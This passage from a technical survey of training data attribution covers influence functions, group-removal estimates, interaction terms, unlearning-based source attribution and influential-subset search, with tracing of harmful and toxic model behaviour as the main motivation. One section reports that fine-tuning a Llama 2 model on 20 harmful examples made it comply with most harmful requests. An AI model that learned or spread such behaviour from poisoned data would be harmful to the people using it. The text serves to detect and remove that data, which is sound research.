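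After that replacement, their second correction was to average only the ten highest token scores in each document. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, a plain comparison of gradients, with no Hessian, had a recall of 0.01. Log-odds gradients alone raised it to 0.35, the ten-token average alone to 0.30, and both together to 1.00. Across six methods and all the settings, the two corrections raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The queue rules remained difficult, and the best method on them, EK-FAC, averaged 0.55 after correction.

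### How much of the decline comes from repetition

Averaging over a document cannot by itself explain why recall falls as a fact is repeated, because the documents are about equally long at every level of repetition. Something must also weaken the useful tokens' contribution relative to the rest, and CATT's training setup suggests a possible cause. Yu and colleagues held training at about 1,000 steps, so the model trained on each document 200 times when each fact had one document, but only 4 times when each fact had 50. It trained on the fact 200 times in both cases, but on any particular wording far less often in the second. The model would then probably predict the fact well and the incidental wording poorly, so the incidental words would dominate the gradient. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the benchmark cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of passes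 because the two change together.

The results for each correction alone also suggest that the vanishing gradient is a bigger problem than averaging. In the function task without distractors, log-odds gradients alone raised average recall from 0.59 to 1.00 for EK-FAC and from 0.07 to 0.99 for the plain gradient comparison. The ten-token average alone raised recall to 0.89 and 0.12, respectively.

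With distractors included, the plain comparison needed both corrections. But the distractors were only about 12 tokens long, and averaging over a full document favours short documents. Summing the log-odds token scores instead of averaging them raised recall from 0.05 to 0.85, so much of the ten-token average's benefit there came from removing this length bias, which is unrelated to redundancy.

TRAK's recall collapses for a different reason. TRAK uses log-odds gradients and applies a factor that roughly restores the missing $1-p$, but dropping this factor hardly changed its recall in the function task without distractors. How much TRAK compresses the gradients mattered much more. The standard version compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers, which is all it has to distinguish 2,500 documents when there are 50 per fact. With about 127,000 numbers, recall fell from 0.97 to 0.51 as repetition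 increased, compared with 0.88 to 0.07 for the standard version.

Some of the remaining decline may come from how TRAK handles curvature. If $k$ documents have the same log-odds gradient, they multiply the curvature in that direction by $k$, so each gets roughly $1/k$ of the score it would get alone. Changing the loss would not remove this effect.

Corpus size can also matter. With ten documents per fact, doubling the number of facts from 50 to 100 cut EK-FAC's recall from 0.67 to 0.22, a bigger drop than when each fact went from 1 document to 50. Most other methods changed much less. Repetition does harm these rankings, but the main declines reported in CATT overstate the harm from redundancy alone.

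The log-odds correction makes the score more useful for finding documents that teach the answer, but a far worse estimate of the leave-one-out effect. In the one-parameter example, using the log-odds gradient with the original Hessian gives each document a score of 4.2 when there is one copy, 2.4 when there are ten and 1.6 when there are a hundred. A document with 99 duplicates therefore keeps more than a third of the score it would have alone, although removing it still lowers the log-odds by only 0.0085.

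### Documents that state a fact and documents that matter

A ranking can be good at finding every document that teaches a fact but bad at finding the ones whose removal makes the model forget it. A test on FTRACE-TREX, a dataset that Akyürek and colleagues made from Wikipedia sentences, measures these two abilities separately. The dataset has about 1.56 million training examples, each a sentence with a name or term blanked out, and annotations of which examples state which fact.

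Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on this data and chose 50 facts it had apparently learned in the process. For each method, they removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. The annotations linked the same number of examples to the 50 facts.

| Examples removed | Share of annotated examples among them | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
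| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds gradients | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, both corrections | 28% | 46 |

Models retrained on all the data answered 86% of the questions correctly, so removing every example known to state the facts left most of the facts intact. The pretraining text is a likely reason. Akyürek and colleagues used a larger model of the same family and note that its pretraining corpus included all of Wikipedia. They suggest that the model may already be close to giving the right answer before fine-tuning makes it do so. If so, the fine-tuning examples repeated facts in pretraining documents that nobody had removed.

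The gradient methods did more damage partly because they removed examples that teach what answers to a type of question look like. Removing the examples selected by EK-FAC with both corrections also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same types by about 14 points. Accuracy on facts of different types changed by at most 4 points under any method, so the removals did not make the model much worse in general. Still, a developer trying to remove one fact this way would also partly remove many others of the same type.

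Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues found a similar split in pretraining (*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and searched all 365 million passages for the sources of 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, compresses and stores each passage's gradient once, which took 87 terabytes. It then gives less weight to gradient directions that all the questions share and scales every gradient to the same length, so that long passages with large gradients do not dominate the results.

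They could not retrain such a model for each removal, so they took one extra training step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The average rise was 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's top ten passages and 0.83 for BM25's. But BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first such passage, was 0.69, against 0.34 for TrackStar.

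The extra step measures how adding a passage changes a finished model. A model that has seen a fact many times may gain little from another statement of it, even if the earlier statements were essential. In a separate set of Wikipedia sentences, the ones annotated as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while the ones TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90. Some of TrackStar's choices supported the fact only indirectly, such as a passage saying that a man was born in Amsterdam when the question was about his native language.

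Repetition may also affect TrackStar's results at this scale. For facts whose two names occurred together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of its top results stated the fact. The share was lower for facts with more than 10,000 such passages. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts early, so their gradients were small at the final checkpoint. They also note that some of the most frequent "facts" were badly formed, such as a question about which country "City" is in, so frequency was not the only difference.

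### When word matching stops working

BM25's advantage over gradient methods depends on the training example and the test sharing words. Akyürek and colleagues found that BM25 outperformed every gradient and embedding method they tested on real facts. On invented facts whose entities went by several names, TracIn always ranked a correct example first, while BM25's mean reciprocal rank was 0.88. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that paraphrasing sharply reduced BM25's precision and recall. It also reports that TracIn missed supporting facts when the training example asked a different question from the test, so gradient methods can also fail when a fact's form changes.

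Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, reduced the overlap in another way, by replacing names in the training evidence with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, and tracing the resulting false beliefs. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, BM25 found 24% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while a method that compares gradients by their angle found 58%. Comparing the model's internal activations for the two texts found 55% and takes much less computation. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the two model-based methods were equal.

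A method's measured performance also depends on how many candidates it ranks. Akyürek and colleagues ranked only a short list that always included the right ones. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK in a similar way, with 300 wrong candidates per question, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.40, but it was only 0.001 when they ranked all 19.6 million sentences. Results from short lists are therefore weak evidence of how well a method can trace a fact through a pretraining corpus.

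For safety, the more relevant test is whether these methods can find harmful examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, argue that the methods mostly can't. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, and it then complied with about 90% of harmful requests. When half the examples were harmful, the top-ranked example for a harmful answer was harmful at least 92% of the time under all three gradient methods. With 230 harmless examples, that rate fell to at most 7%, no better than picking at random, while comparing activations still ranked a harmful example first 98% of the time.

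They blame errors in approximating the Hessian, fine-tuning that has not converged, and the assumption that a change in parameters reflects a change in behaviour. Their experiment cannot show whether redundancy contributed, because they kept the number of harmful examples fixed. They did not test EK-FAC.

Jiao and colleagues got less discouraging results on a harder version of the task, with fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the gradient-based method EK-FAC had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.61, compared with less than 0.01 for a random ranking. But its score dropped to 0.33 after they added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests. The score for comparing activations fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and the score for Wildguard, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only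 from 0.83 to 0.82. A developer who removed the examples EK-FAC ranked highest would therefore have removed some that teach the model to refuse.

These tests check whether a method finds the examples that a researcher has labelled. Removal experiments check the scores more directly. *LoRIF* presents a way of compressing stored gradients that has worked with models of up to 70 billion parameters. In its leave-one-out test on GPT2-small, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects of removal, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method of the same kind.

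Removing groups of sequences from the full training set of 232,585 had clearer effects. For ten test passages, removing the top-ranked quarter of the sequences raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, by 13.1 on average. Removing the bottom-ranked quarter lowered it by 4.2. Both removals shortened training equally, so the difference must come from which sequences were removed. Scores that rank individual documents only moderately well can evidently still identify large groups that matter, at least in ordinary text that hasn't been filled with copies of the same fact.

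## Estimating the effect of removing a whole group

A developer facing redundancy needs to know what happens when a whole set of documents is missing. Let $S$ be that set, and let $\theta^*_{-S}$ be the parameters that result from training again without any of its members. The leave-group-out effect is

$$\mathrm{LGO}(S) = B(\theta^*_{-S}) - B(\theta^*).$$

From here on, the behaviour score $B$ is the model's loss on a harmful answer, so documents that teach the answer have positive scores.

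Retraining can measure this effect for a few groups, but even a thousand documents form far too many groups to test, so researchers again turn to influence functions. The derivation is the same as for one document, except that the extra weight $\epsilon$ now applies to every document in $S$ at once. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ gives

$$\mathrm{LGO}(S) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla B(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \sum_{z \in S} \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

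The right-hand side is the sum of the members' individual scores, because the same $\nabla B$ and $H^{-1}$ multiply every document's gradient. This additivity lets a developer find the 100 documents with the largest predicted joint effect by taking the 100 highest scores. But the additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of retraining, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out.

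The formula assumes that the parameters move in proportion to the weight removed, and that the behaviour score changes in proportion to that movement. Either assumption can fail when a group is removed, and the proposed corrections differ in which assumption they address.

### Good rankings, wrong sizes

Koh, Ang and colleagues tested these sums on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). Their five datasets covered hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and compared the sums with the results of retraining without each group.

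The groups were chosen in an attempt to make the sums of individual influence estimates fail. Some groups shared a feature value, some formed clusters, and some consisted of examples that all had a high influence on the same test example. Redundant clusters were considered one way the sums could fail.

The sums still ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. But they were often far from the actual effects, and usually too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the loss on a test example. Koh and colleagues also tried groups that arise naturally, such as all the sentences that one paid worker wrote for a language dataset, and found correlations of 0.77 to 0.86.

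Why were the sums too small? The Hessian $H$ measures the curvature of the loss on all the data, including the documents about to be removed. Those documents resist the very change that their removal would cause, and their resistance should disappear along with them. A Newton step accounts for this by using only the curvature of the documents that remain:

$$\theta^*_{-S} - \theta^* \approx \Big(H - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in S} H_z\Big)^{-1} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{z \in S} \nabla L(z, \theta^*),$$

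where $H_z$ is the Hessian of the loss on document $z$. On most of the datasets this nearly matched retraining.

When the group consists of identical copies, Koh and colleagues show that for a linear classifier the Newton step reduces to a simple correction:

$$\text{Newton estimate} = \frac{\text{sum of the scores}}{1 - s}.$$

Here $s$ is roughly the copies' share of the curvature in the direction they pull. In the one-parameter model with ten copies of a harmful document, removing one copy was predicted to lower the log-odds by 0.079, which sums to 0.79 for all ten. Removing all ten actually lowered them by 3.36. The copies supply about 76% of the curvature, and dividing 0.79 by the remaining 24% gives about 3.36. The match is exact before rounding because removing the copies leaves only a quadratic penalty.

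That model also reproduces the pattern of good rankings and wrong sizes. For 1, 10 and 100 copies, the sums are 0.69, 0.79 and 0.84, while the true falls are 1.63, 3.36 and 5.25. The sums are in the right order, but they differ so little that a modest error in the Hessian could easily reverse it.

Koh and colleagues constructed data on which the rankings fail. If $s$ is near 1 for some groups and near 0 for others, the sums can be almost unrelated to the Newton estimates, even when each group consists of copies of a single point. With more varied groups, the sum and the Newton estimate can have opposite signs. They concluded that real datasets must have some property that prevents this, but did not identify it.

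Removing a group of redundant documents may well be a large change, even when the group is small. The size of the change depends on the group's share of the curvature in one direction, which may have little to do with its share of the corpus. Ten documents among a billion can supply nearly all the curvature for a claim that appears nowhere else. Removing five of them would leave half of that curvature, and removing all ten would leave almost none.

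### Cheaper ways to correct the parameters

A Newton step needs a new matrix inverse for every group, which takes a lot of computation, and its estimate for a group is not the sum of its estimates for the individual documents. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, keep this additivity by taking a separate Newton step for each document and summing the results. In logistic regression, this only requires dividing each document's influence score by one minus that document's share of the curvature. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from five datasets and found that the rescaled sums were close to the true effects, while sums of the original scores were usually too small.

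Their guarantee assumes that the gradients and curvatures of different documents barely overlap, but near-duplicates violate this assumption. In the one-parameter model, the rescaled score is exact for a lone document. With ten copies, rescaling raises the score per copy only from 0.079 to 0.086, because the other nine still contribute curvature when one is removed. The ten rescaled scores add up to 0.86, still about a quarter of the true fall.

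Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, instead expanded the parameters to second order in $\epsilon$. The extra term depends on how the average curvature of the removed examples differs from that of the whole dataset, and it grows with the fraction removed. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, including this term raised the correlation between estimated effects and those measured by retraining by at least 15% for groups drawn from a single class, and almost always by more than 40% when over 36% of the data was removed.

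For identical copies, an expansion of this kind amounts to replacing $1/(1-s)$ with the first two terms of its series, $1+s$, which is a good approximation when $s$ is small. With ten copies, it gives 1.40 instead of 3.36. On a small neural network, Basu and colleagues found that neither the plain sum nor their correction correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

The most recent proposal of this kind, *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026), fits the correction to a few directions. The method splits the group into clusters of similar documents and computes how far each cluster would move the parameters. It then chooses a weight for each movement, accounting for the curvature that the removed documents supplied. If the documents are identical copies, one cluster is enough to recover the Newton step.

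Unlike a sum, the clusters also show whether a group's total is near zero because its members have no effect or because some promote an answer and others oppose it. For example, a website might contain both dangerous medical advice and corrections of that advice. In one random group of digit images, two clusters pushed the losses for several digits in opposite directions.

For random groups, the plain sums already ranked well, so the improvement was mainly in the size of the estimates. Unlike a rank correlation, $R^2$ penalises estimates of the wrong size. On the photographs of dogs and fish, with 30% of the data removed, rescaling the plain sum by a single fitted weight raised $R^2$ to 0.891, and using two weighted clusters raised it to 0.945. However, Choi and colleagues compared their estimates with the more local effect that Grosse and colleagues take influence functions to estimate,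 not with full retraining. In that local effect, movement away from the current parameters and outputs is penalised, and removing every document that teaches a behaviour may involve such movement.

### The interaction term

Heo and colleagues leave the first straight line alone and bend the second. They expand the behaviour score to second order in the change of the parameters, $\delta = \theta^*_{-S} - \theta^*$:

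$$B(\theta^* + \delta) - B(\theta^*) \approx \nabla B^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H_B\, \delta.$$

The matrix $H_B$ is the Hessian of the behaviour score, not of the training loss. For $\delta$ they use the ordinary first-order estimate. Writing $u_z = H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$ for the direction in which removing document $z$ moves the parameters, that estimate is

$$\delta \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{z \in S} u_z.$$

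Substituting it into the expansion and multiplying out the square gives

$$\mathrm{LGO}(S) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{z \in S} \nabla B^\top u_z \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2} \sum_{z \in S} \sum_{z' \in S} u_z^\top H_B\, u_{z'}.$$

The first part is the plain sum. The second is the interaction term, which has an entry for every ordered pair of documents, including each document paired with itself. If the behaviour score curves upwards, an entry is positive when the two documents move the parameters in similar directions and negative when the directions are opposite.

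Adding the group to the training data instead of removing it reverses the sign of $\delta$. The plain sum changes sign too, but the interaction term does not, because $\delta$ appears in it twice. This is why the plain sum errs in opposite directions for addition and removal.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.5, and removing any one of ten near-duplicates lowers the log-odds of that answer by 0.2. At this probability, the loss has slope 0.5 and curvature 0.25 in the log-odds. Each document therefore has a score of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, and each pair has an interaction of $0.25 \times 0.2^2 = 0.01$. With 100 ordered pairs, the interaction term is $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.5$.

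| Change in the loss on the harmful answer | Plain sum | With interaction term | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all ten documents | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.43 |
| Add ten more like them | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.57 |

The plain sum underestimates the effect of removing the ten documents and gives nearly twice the true effect of adding ten more. The same arithmetic applies to a useful answer, so a developer who adds near-duplicates to teach it will reduce the loss by less than the summed scores indicate. The exact figures assume that each document shifts the log-odds by 0.2, however many are added or removed.

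The signs also fit the exception that Koh and colleagues found. Removing a group that opposes the harmful answer lowers the loss, so the plain sum is negative. Adding a positive interaction term makes the predicted fall smaller, which means the plain sum overstated it.

Heo and colleagues show that, in logistic regression, two similar examples have a positive interaction if their labels agree and a negative one if their labels differ. Similar examples with the same label are therefore redundant, while similar examples with different labels help the classifier more together than their separate scores indicate.

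### Retraining and data selection

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model. They used logistic regression on handwritten digits, small neural networks on digits, clothing images, concrete strength and medical measurements, and a larger image network on CIFAR-10. To make the task hard, they built each group from a random training example and its nearest neighbours, measured by the similarity of the model's outputs. Each combination had 50 groups of 400 examples, except the smaller concrete dataset, where each group had 100.

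The plain sum did well on some of the digit experiments, but its rank correlation with retraining was near zero on the harder combinations. The interaction term improved the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67. Adding the second-order term from Basu and colleagues to the plain sum gave unstable results. Adding it to the new estimate either made a negligible difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

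Heo and colleagues attribute this instability to which function each method expands. The loss on a given answer is a smooth function of the parameters, but the parameters a neural network reaches in training may not change smoothly as a group is given less weight, because training may settle in a different minimum. Their method avoids the second derivative of the trained parameters with respect to the group's weight, though it still relies on the first.

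They also used the interaction term to choose fine-tuning data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. From a pool of about 270,000 examples, they selected 13,534 for each of seven tasks, such as solving maths problems and answering questions about a text. The procedure adds one example at a time and lowers a candidate's score if it overlaps with examples already chosen.

| Selection method | Average over seven tasks | Maths word problems |
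|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 63.00 | 46.75 |
| Additive influence | 57.31 | 19.35 |
| With interaction term | 66.85 | 52.69 |

Selecting examples by additive influence did worse than selecting them at random. A likely reason is that the highest-scoring examples resemble one another, so many of the selected examples are redundant. In a smaller experiment on digit images, additive selection chose mostly from a few of the ten digits when only a small number of examples could be selected, while the new method kept the digits about as balanced as random selection did. The interaction term gave the best results on five of the seven tasks. On the maths problems, two methods that only matched text embeddings did better than the interaction term, with scores of about 58.

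This is good evidence that redundancy matters when adding data. Overlap reduces the effect of adding another near-duplicate, but it increases the effect of removing the whole cluster. A developer who wants to end a behaviour should therefore include near-duplicates in the group to be removed, rather than avoid them as they would when adding data, although they still have to find them.

### Local estimates of a large change

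In their retraining experiments, Heo and colleagues removed similar examples, but seldom all of them. A group of 400 is less than 1% of the 60,000 digit images in the standard training set, so thousands of images of the same digit remained. Removing every document that teaches a behaviour is a much larger change for the model.

In the one-parameter model with ten copies, the harmful answer starts with a probability of 0.966, and removing all ten copies raises the loss on it by 0.66. The corrections described above give the following estimates.

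| Estimate of the parameter change | Straight-line score | With interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| First-order (log-odds fall by 0.79) | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| Newton step (log-odds fall by 3.36) | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Adding the interaction term to the first-order estimate raises the prediction from 4% to about 6% of the true effect. Even with the exact change in the parameters, the prediction is less than half the true effect. This is because the loss is nearly flat where the model starts, and we can't predict how steeply it rises further away from its slope and curvature at that point.

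If the behaviour score were the log-odds, which are linear in this model's parameter, the interaction term would be zero and the Newton step alone would give the right answer. This is not guaranteed for a real network, because its log-odds are not linear in its parameters and retraining may lead to a distant set of parameters.

No local estimate could work in versions A and B of the ten-document example, because every derivative at the full corpus is zero. A low predicted group effect is therefore weak evidence that the group is harmless, especially when the model already gives the harmful answer with near certainty.

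### Learning a group score from retrained models

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, learn a group score from actual training runs. They fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded its loss on test examples. They then trained a text encoder, AirRep, to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss.

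The encoder turns each text into a vector $e$. The score of a training set $S$ for a test example $x$ is

$$f(x, S) = e_x^\top \sum_{z \in S} \alpha_z\, e_z, \qquad \alpha_z = \frac{\exp |e_x^\top e_z|}{\sum_{z' \in S} \exp |e_x^\top e_{z'}|}.$$

The weights $\alpha_z$ add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average in which training examples related to the test example count for more. If relevant documents already hold nearly all the weight, adding another copy of one barely changes the average. This resembles accounting for redundancy, which a plain sum cannot do. But the weights depend on how closely each document matches the test example, not on how closely documents match one another, so the score can treat two relevant documents that teach different things like two copies of the same document.

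Sun, Liu and colleagues tested AirRep on four unseen fine-tuning datasets. For each dataset, they trained models on 100 random subsets and compared the predicted ranking of the subsets with the models' actual losses. The average rank correlation was 0.26 for AirRep and 0.18 for LoGRA, the best gradient method they tested. AirRep's correlation fell to 0.20 when they replaced its weighted average with a plain one, so the weighting accounts for most of its lead. Applying the same weighting to LoGRA's scores without training helped only slightly.

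These correlations are low in absolute terms, although they are for single test examples, where training noise is large. Training on a random subset also differs from removing every document on a subject. AirRep's training subsets each contained 1% of a larger pool, so a document's few near-duplicates were usually absent. The encoder could therefore learn what a document contributes more or less alone, but its training included no cases where every document teaching the same thing was removed from a full corpus. The experiments covered only fine-tuning.

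### Attributing a behaviour to whole datasets

Pretraining corpora usually combine a limited number of sources, such as books, news and web pages. With eight sources, there are only eight single-source removals to consider. If all the harmful documents came from one source, removing it would leave no harmful documents to teach the same behaviour. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) uses a method called UnTrac to estimate the effect of removing a source.

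UnTrac starts from the fully trained model and changes its parameters step by step to raise the loss on one source. This is a simple form of unlearning. The source's score is the resulting rise in loss on a set of harmful texts. A variant, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the harmful texts instead and scores each source by how much the loss on it rises, so one unlearning run covers every source.

To check the scores, Isonuma and Titov pretrained a 125-million-parameter model on eight sources, then again without each source in turn. They kept the number of training steps the same so that removing a large source wouldn't also shorten training. They measured behaviour by the model's loss on toxic language, text with gender stereotypes and false answers to questions. The table shows the correlation between estimated and measured effects when all the sources were the same size.

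| Method | Toxic language | Stereotypes | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Isonuma and Titov tested two versions of the influence function, and the results here are for the more stable one. When the sources differed in size, its correlation fell to about −0.35 for toxic language and false answers, while the unlearning methods stayed between 0.25 and 0.52. Each correlation is based on only eight sources, though they averaged over several subsets of the test data to make the figures more reliable. They also used the toxic-language results to choose the settings for unlearning, so the unlearning figures for toxic language are probably somewhat too high.

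Isonuma and Titov show that an influence function approximates a single step of unlearning. Their own methods also did poorly when limited to one step, but UnTrac's correlation rose as unlearning continued. This suggests that following the model through a larger change captures effects that a local estimate misses.

But unlearning a source differs from never having trained on it. If two sources contain the same toxic text, training in reverse on either one should make the model worse at predicting that text, so both should receive high scores. Retraining with only one of them removed would change little. Unlearning might therefore be better than leave-one-out retraining at revealing that a source contains harmful material, but it might also overstate the effect of removing that source. A Shapley value over sources would divide the credit between the two, but a developer who wants to eliminate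 the toxic text from the training data has to remove it from both.

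## Finding which documents belong in the group

A group score is useful only to a developer who already has a group to score. Suppose that 100 documents in a corpus of a million teach a harmful answer, and the developer does not know which ones. The number of possible groups is

$$\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{100} \approx 10^{442}.$$

Checking every group is impractical even for tiny datasets. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) calculate in *Finding Most Influential Sets* that, at a microsecond per group, scoring every group of 10 from 100 data points would take about 200 days, and scoring every group of 11 would take four and a half years.

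Most influential subset selection is the problem of finding the group of documents, of a given size, whose removal changes the behaviour score the most. One shortcut is to score each document separately and take the top 100. A more careful method, the adaptive greedy algorithm, removes the top-scoring document, retrains the model, rescores the remaining documents and repeats.

Neither shortcut works in the ten-document example, because every single-document effect is zero. The measured effect would stay at zero until a greedy search had removed all ten documents in version A, or eight of them in version B, so the search would have no basis for choosing those documents.

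### Amplification, masking and cancellation

The shortcuts can also fail when the single-document effects are not zero. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows this for linear regression, where every effect can be computed exactly.

For example, suppose we fit a line through the origin to 27 points: three at (3, 4), three at (1, 5) and 21 at (1, 0). The slope, which is exactly 1, is the behaviour score, and a developer wants to lower it as much as possible by removing three points.

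| Points removed | Sum of separate effects | Actual fall in slope |
|---|---|---|
| Three at (1, 5) | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| One at (1, 5) and two at (3, 4) | 0.223 | 0.313 |
| Three at (3, 4) | 0.214 | 0.375 |

A single point at (1, 5) has an effect of 0.080, compared with 0.071 for one at (3, 4), so ranking points by their individual effects selects the three at (1, 5), which is the worst choice in the table. The greedy algorithm also starts by removing a point at (1, 5). The points at (3, 4) then become more important, so it removes two of them, but it cannot undo its first choice.

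Hu and colleagues use the term amplification for a group effect that is much larger than the sum of the separate effects. If a dataset contains $c$ identical points, each supplying a share $h$ of the curvature, they show that

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

Each point at (3, 4) supplies about 18% of the curvature, which makes the ratio 5.25. The ratio grows without limit as the copies' combined share of the curvature approaches 100%. The points at (1, 5) are also copies of one another, but each supplies only 2%, so removing them together adds little compared with removing them separately.

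The points at (3, 4) are also masked. Under Konrad and Kuschnig's definition, a member of the best group of size $k$ is masked if at least $k$ points outside the group have larger separate effects. Here $k$ is 3, and the three points at (1, 5) all have larger separate effects than any member of the best group. Statisticians have long known of a similar problem in outlier detection, where tests that examine one point at a time can miss outliers because other outliers are present.

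In cancellation, removing an extra point undoes part of the effect of removing the others. This can happen when a line has both a slope and an intercept. Suppose five points at $x = -2, -1, 0, 1, 2$ have heights $-2, 0, 0, 0, 12$, and the behaviour score is the line's height at $x = 0$, which is 2. Removing the rightmost point lowers the score by 2.2, and removing the leftmost lowers it by 0.8. These are the two largest separate effects, but removing both points lowers the score by only 2.0. The rightmost point tilts the line so steeply that it passes below the leftmost point. Without the rightmost point, the line passes above the leftmost point, so removing the leftmost point then raises the score.

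The greedy algorithm avoids this mistake because it rescores the remaining points after each removal. It removes the rightmost point and then the one at $x = -1$, which lowers the score by 2.4 in total. But removing the two leftmost points, the best pair, lowers it by 4.0. Hu and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the best pair in a certain class of regressions with cancellation if that pair includes the point with the largest separate effect, a condition this example doesn't meet.

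In their experiments, the greedy algorithm beat a one-pass ranking at every group size tested, on a regression for concrete strength, a simple classifier and a small neural network for handwritten digits. For the network, they averaged over five models to reduce training noise. With five models, a full greedy search for 1,000 documents would take 5,000 training runs, although they used approximations to avoid some of the work.

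A classical theorem guarantees that a greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible effect if successive choices bring diminishing returns. But removing redundant documents tends to bring increasing returns, because the last removals matter most. Hu and colleagues also found that a second-order approximation of the group effect generally doesn't have diminishing returns, and they doubt that the true effect does.

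The theoretical examples were built to make rankings fail, but *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) also finds failures in natural data that no adversary chose.

### An exact search for one regression coefficient

Konrad and Kuschnig give an algorithm that always finds the best group for a regression with a single slope. Let $r_i$ be the vertical distance of point $i$ above the fitted line. Removing a group $S$ lowers the slope by exactly

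$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}.$$

The numerator measures how strongly the removed points pulled the slope upwards, and the denominator is the curvature that remains without them. A group can therefore have a large effect either because its points pull strongly or because the remaining points do little to constrain the slope.

The algorithm starts with a guess $\eta$ for the largest possible fall in the slope. It gives each point the score $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$, takes the $k$ highest, computes how much the slope would fall if they were removed, and uses that as the next guess. It stops when the group no longer changes. In the example with 27 points, starting from $\eta = 0$, the points at (1, 5) score 4 and those at (3, 4) score 3, so the first group is the three points at (1, 5). Removing them would lower the slope by 0.25. With $\eta = 0.25$, the scores become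 4.25 and 5.25, so the algorithm switches to the three points at (3, 4), which form the best group.

Finding the best 100,000 points out of a million took less than a fifth of a second. The guarantee also covers one coefficient in a regression with other variables, if the developer first subtracts what those variables predict and keeps the predictions fixed. It does not extend to nonlinear models in general, and so not to language models.

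Konrad and Kuschnig used exact answers to measure how far greedy searches fall short on data from seven randomised trials of microcredit. The greedy search often came close to the largest possible effect but chose a different group of people than the exact search did. In a trial from Mongolia, the best group changed abruptly at one size, and the greedy search's effect stayed below the maximum at larger sizes. Getting a different group may not matter to a developer who only wants to weaken a behaviour, but it matters to one who wants to know where the behaviour came from.

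### Candidate groups in a text corpus

For a language model, a developer has to use other information to form plausible groups of documents and then test them. The table shows what the four main grouping methods are likely to catch. Its entries are inferences from how the methods work, because nobody appears to have compared all four on planted examples of each kind.

| Grouped by | Copies | Paraphrases | Thinly spread traits |
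|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Only within one source | Only within one source | Rarely |
| Topic or text embedding | Yes, among much else | Mostly | Rarely |
| Near-duplicate detection | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Gradients or activations | Yes | Often | Sometimes |

Any of these can split a redundant set. If five of the ten documents are in one group and five in another, removing either group leaves enough documents to teach the advice in both version A and version B. Both groups then have zero effect, as the single documents did. Using fewer, larger groups makes this less likely, but Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that broad groups can hide opposing effects.

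*Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes this trade-off for a model trained on photographs of faces. The study used 12 clusters because with more, the clusters were too similar to one another, which could make it unclear which one had the most influence.

Grouping documents by source website works well if one site published them all, and it requires no judgement about their content. However, it misses copies on other sites, and there are far too many sites to test each one by retraining. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) counted 18,500 site names with more than 1,000 documents each and another 14.7 million with fewer (*Organize the Web*). *From Behavior to Provenance* points out that knowing a document's origin does not establish that it caused a behaviour. The developer therefore still has to test the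 effect of removing the source.

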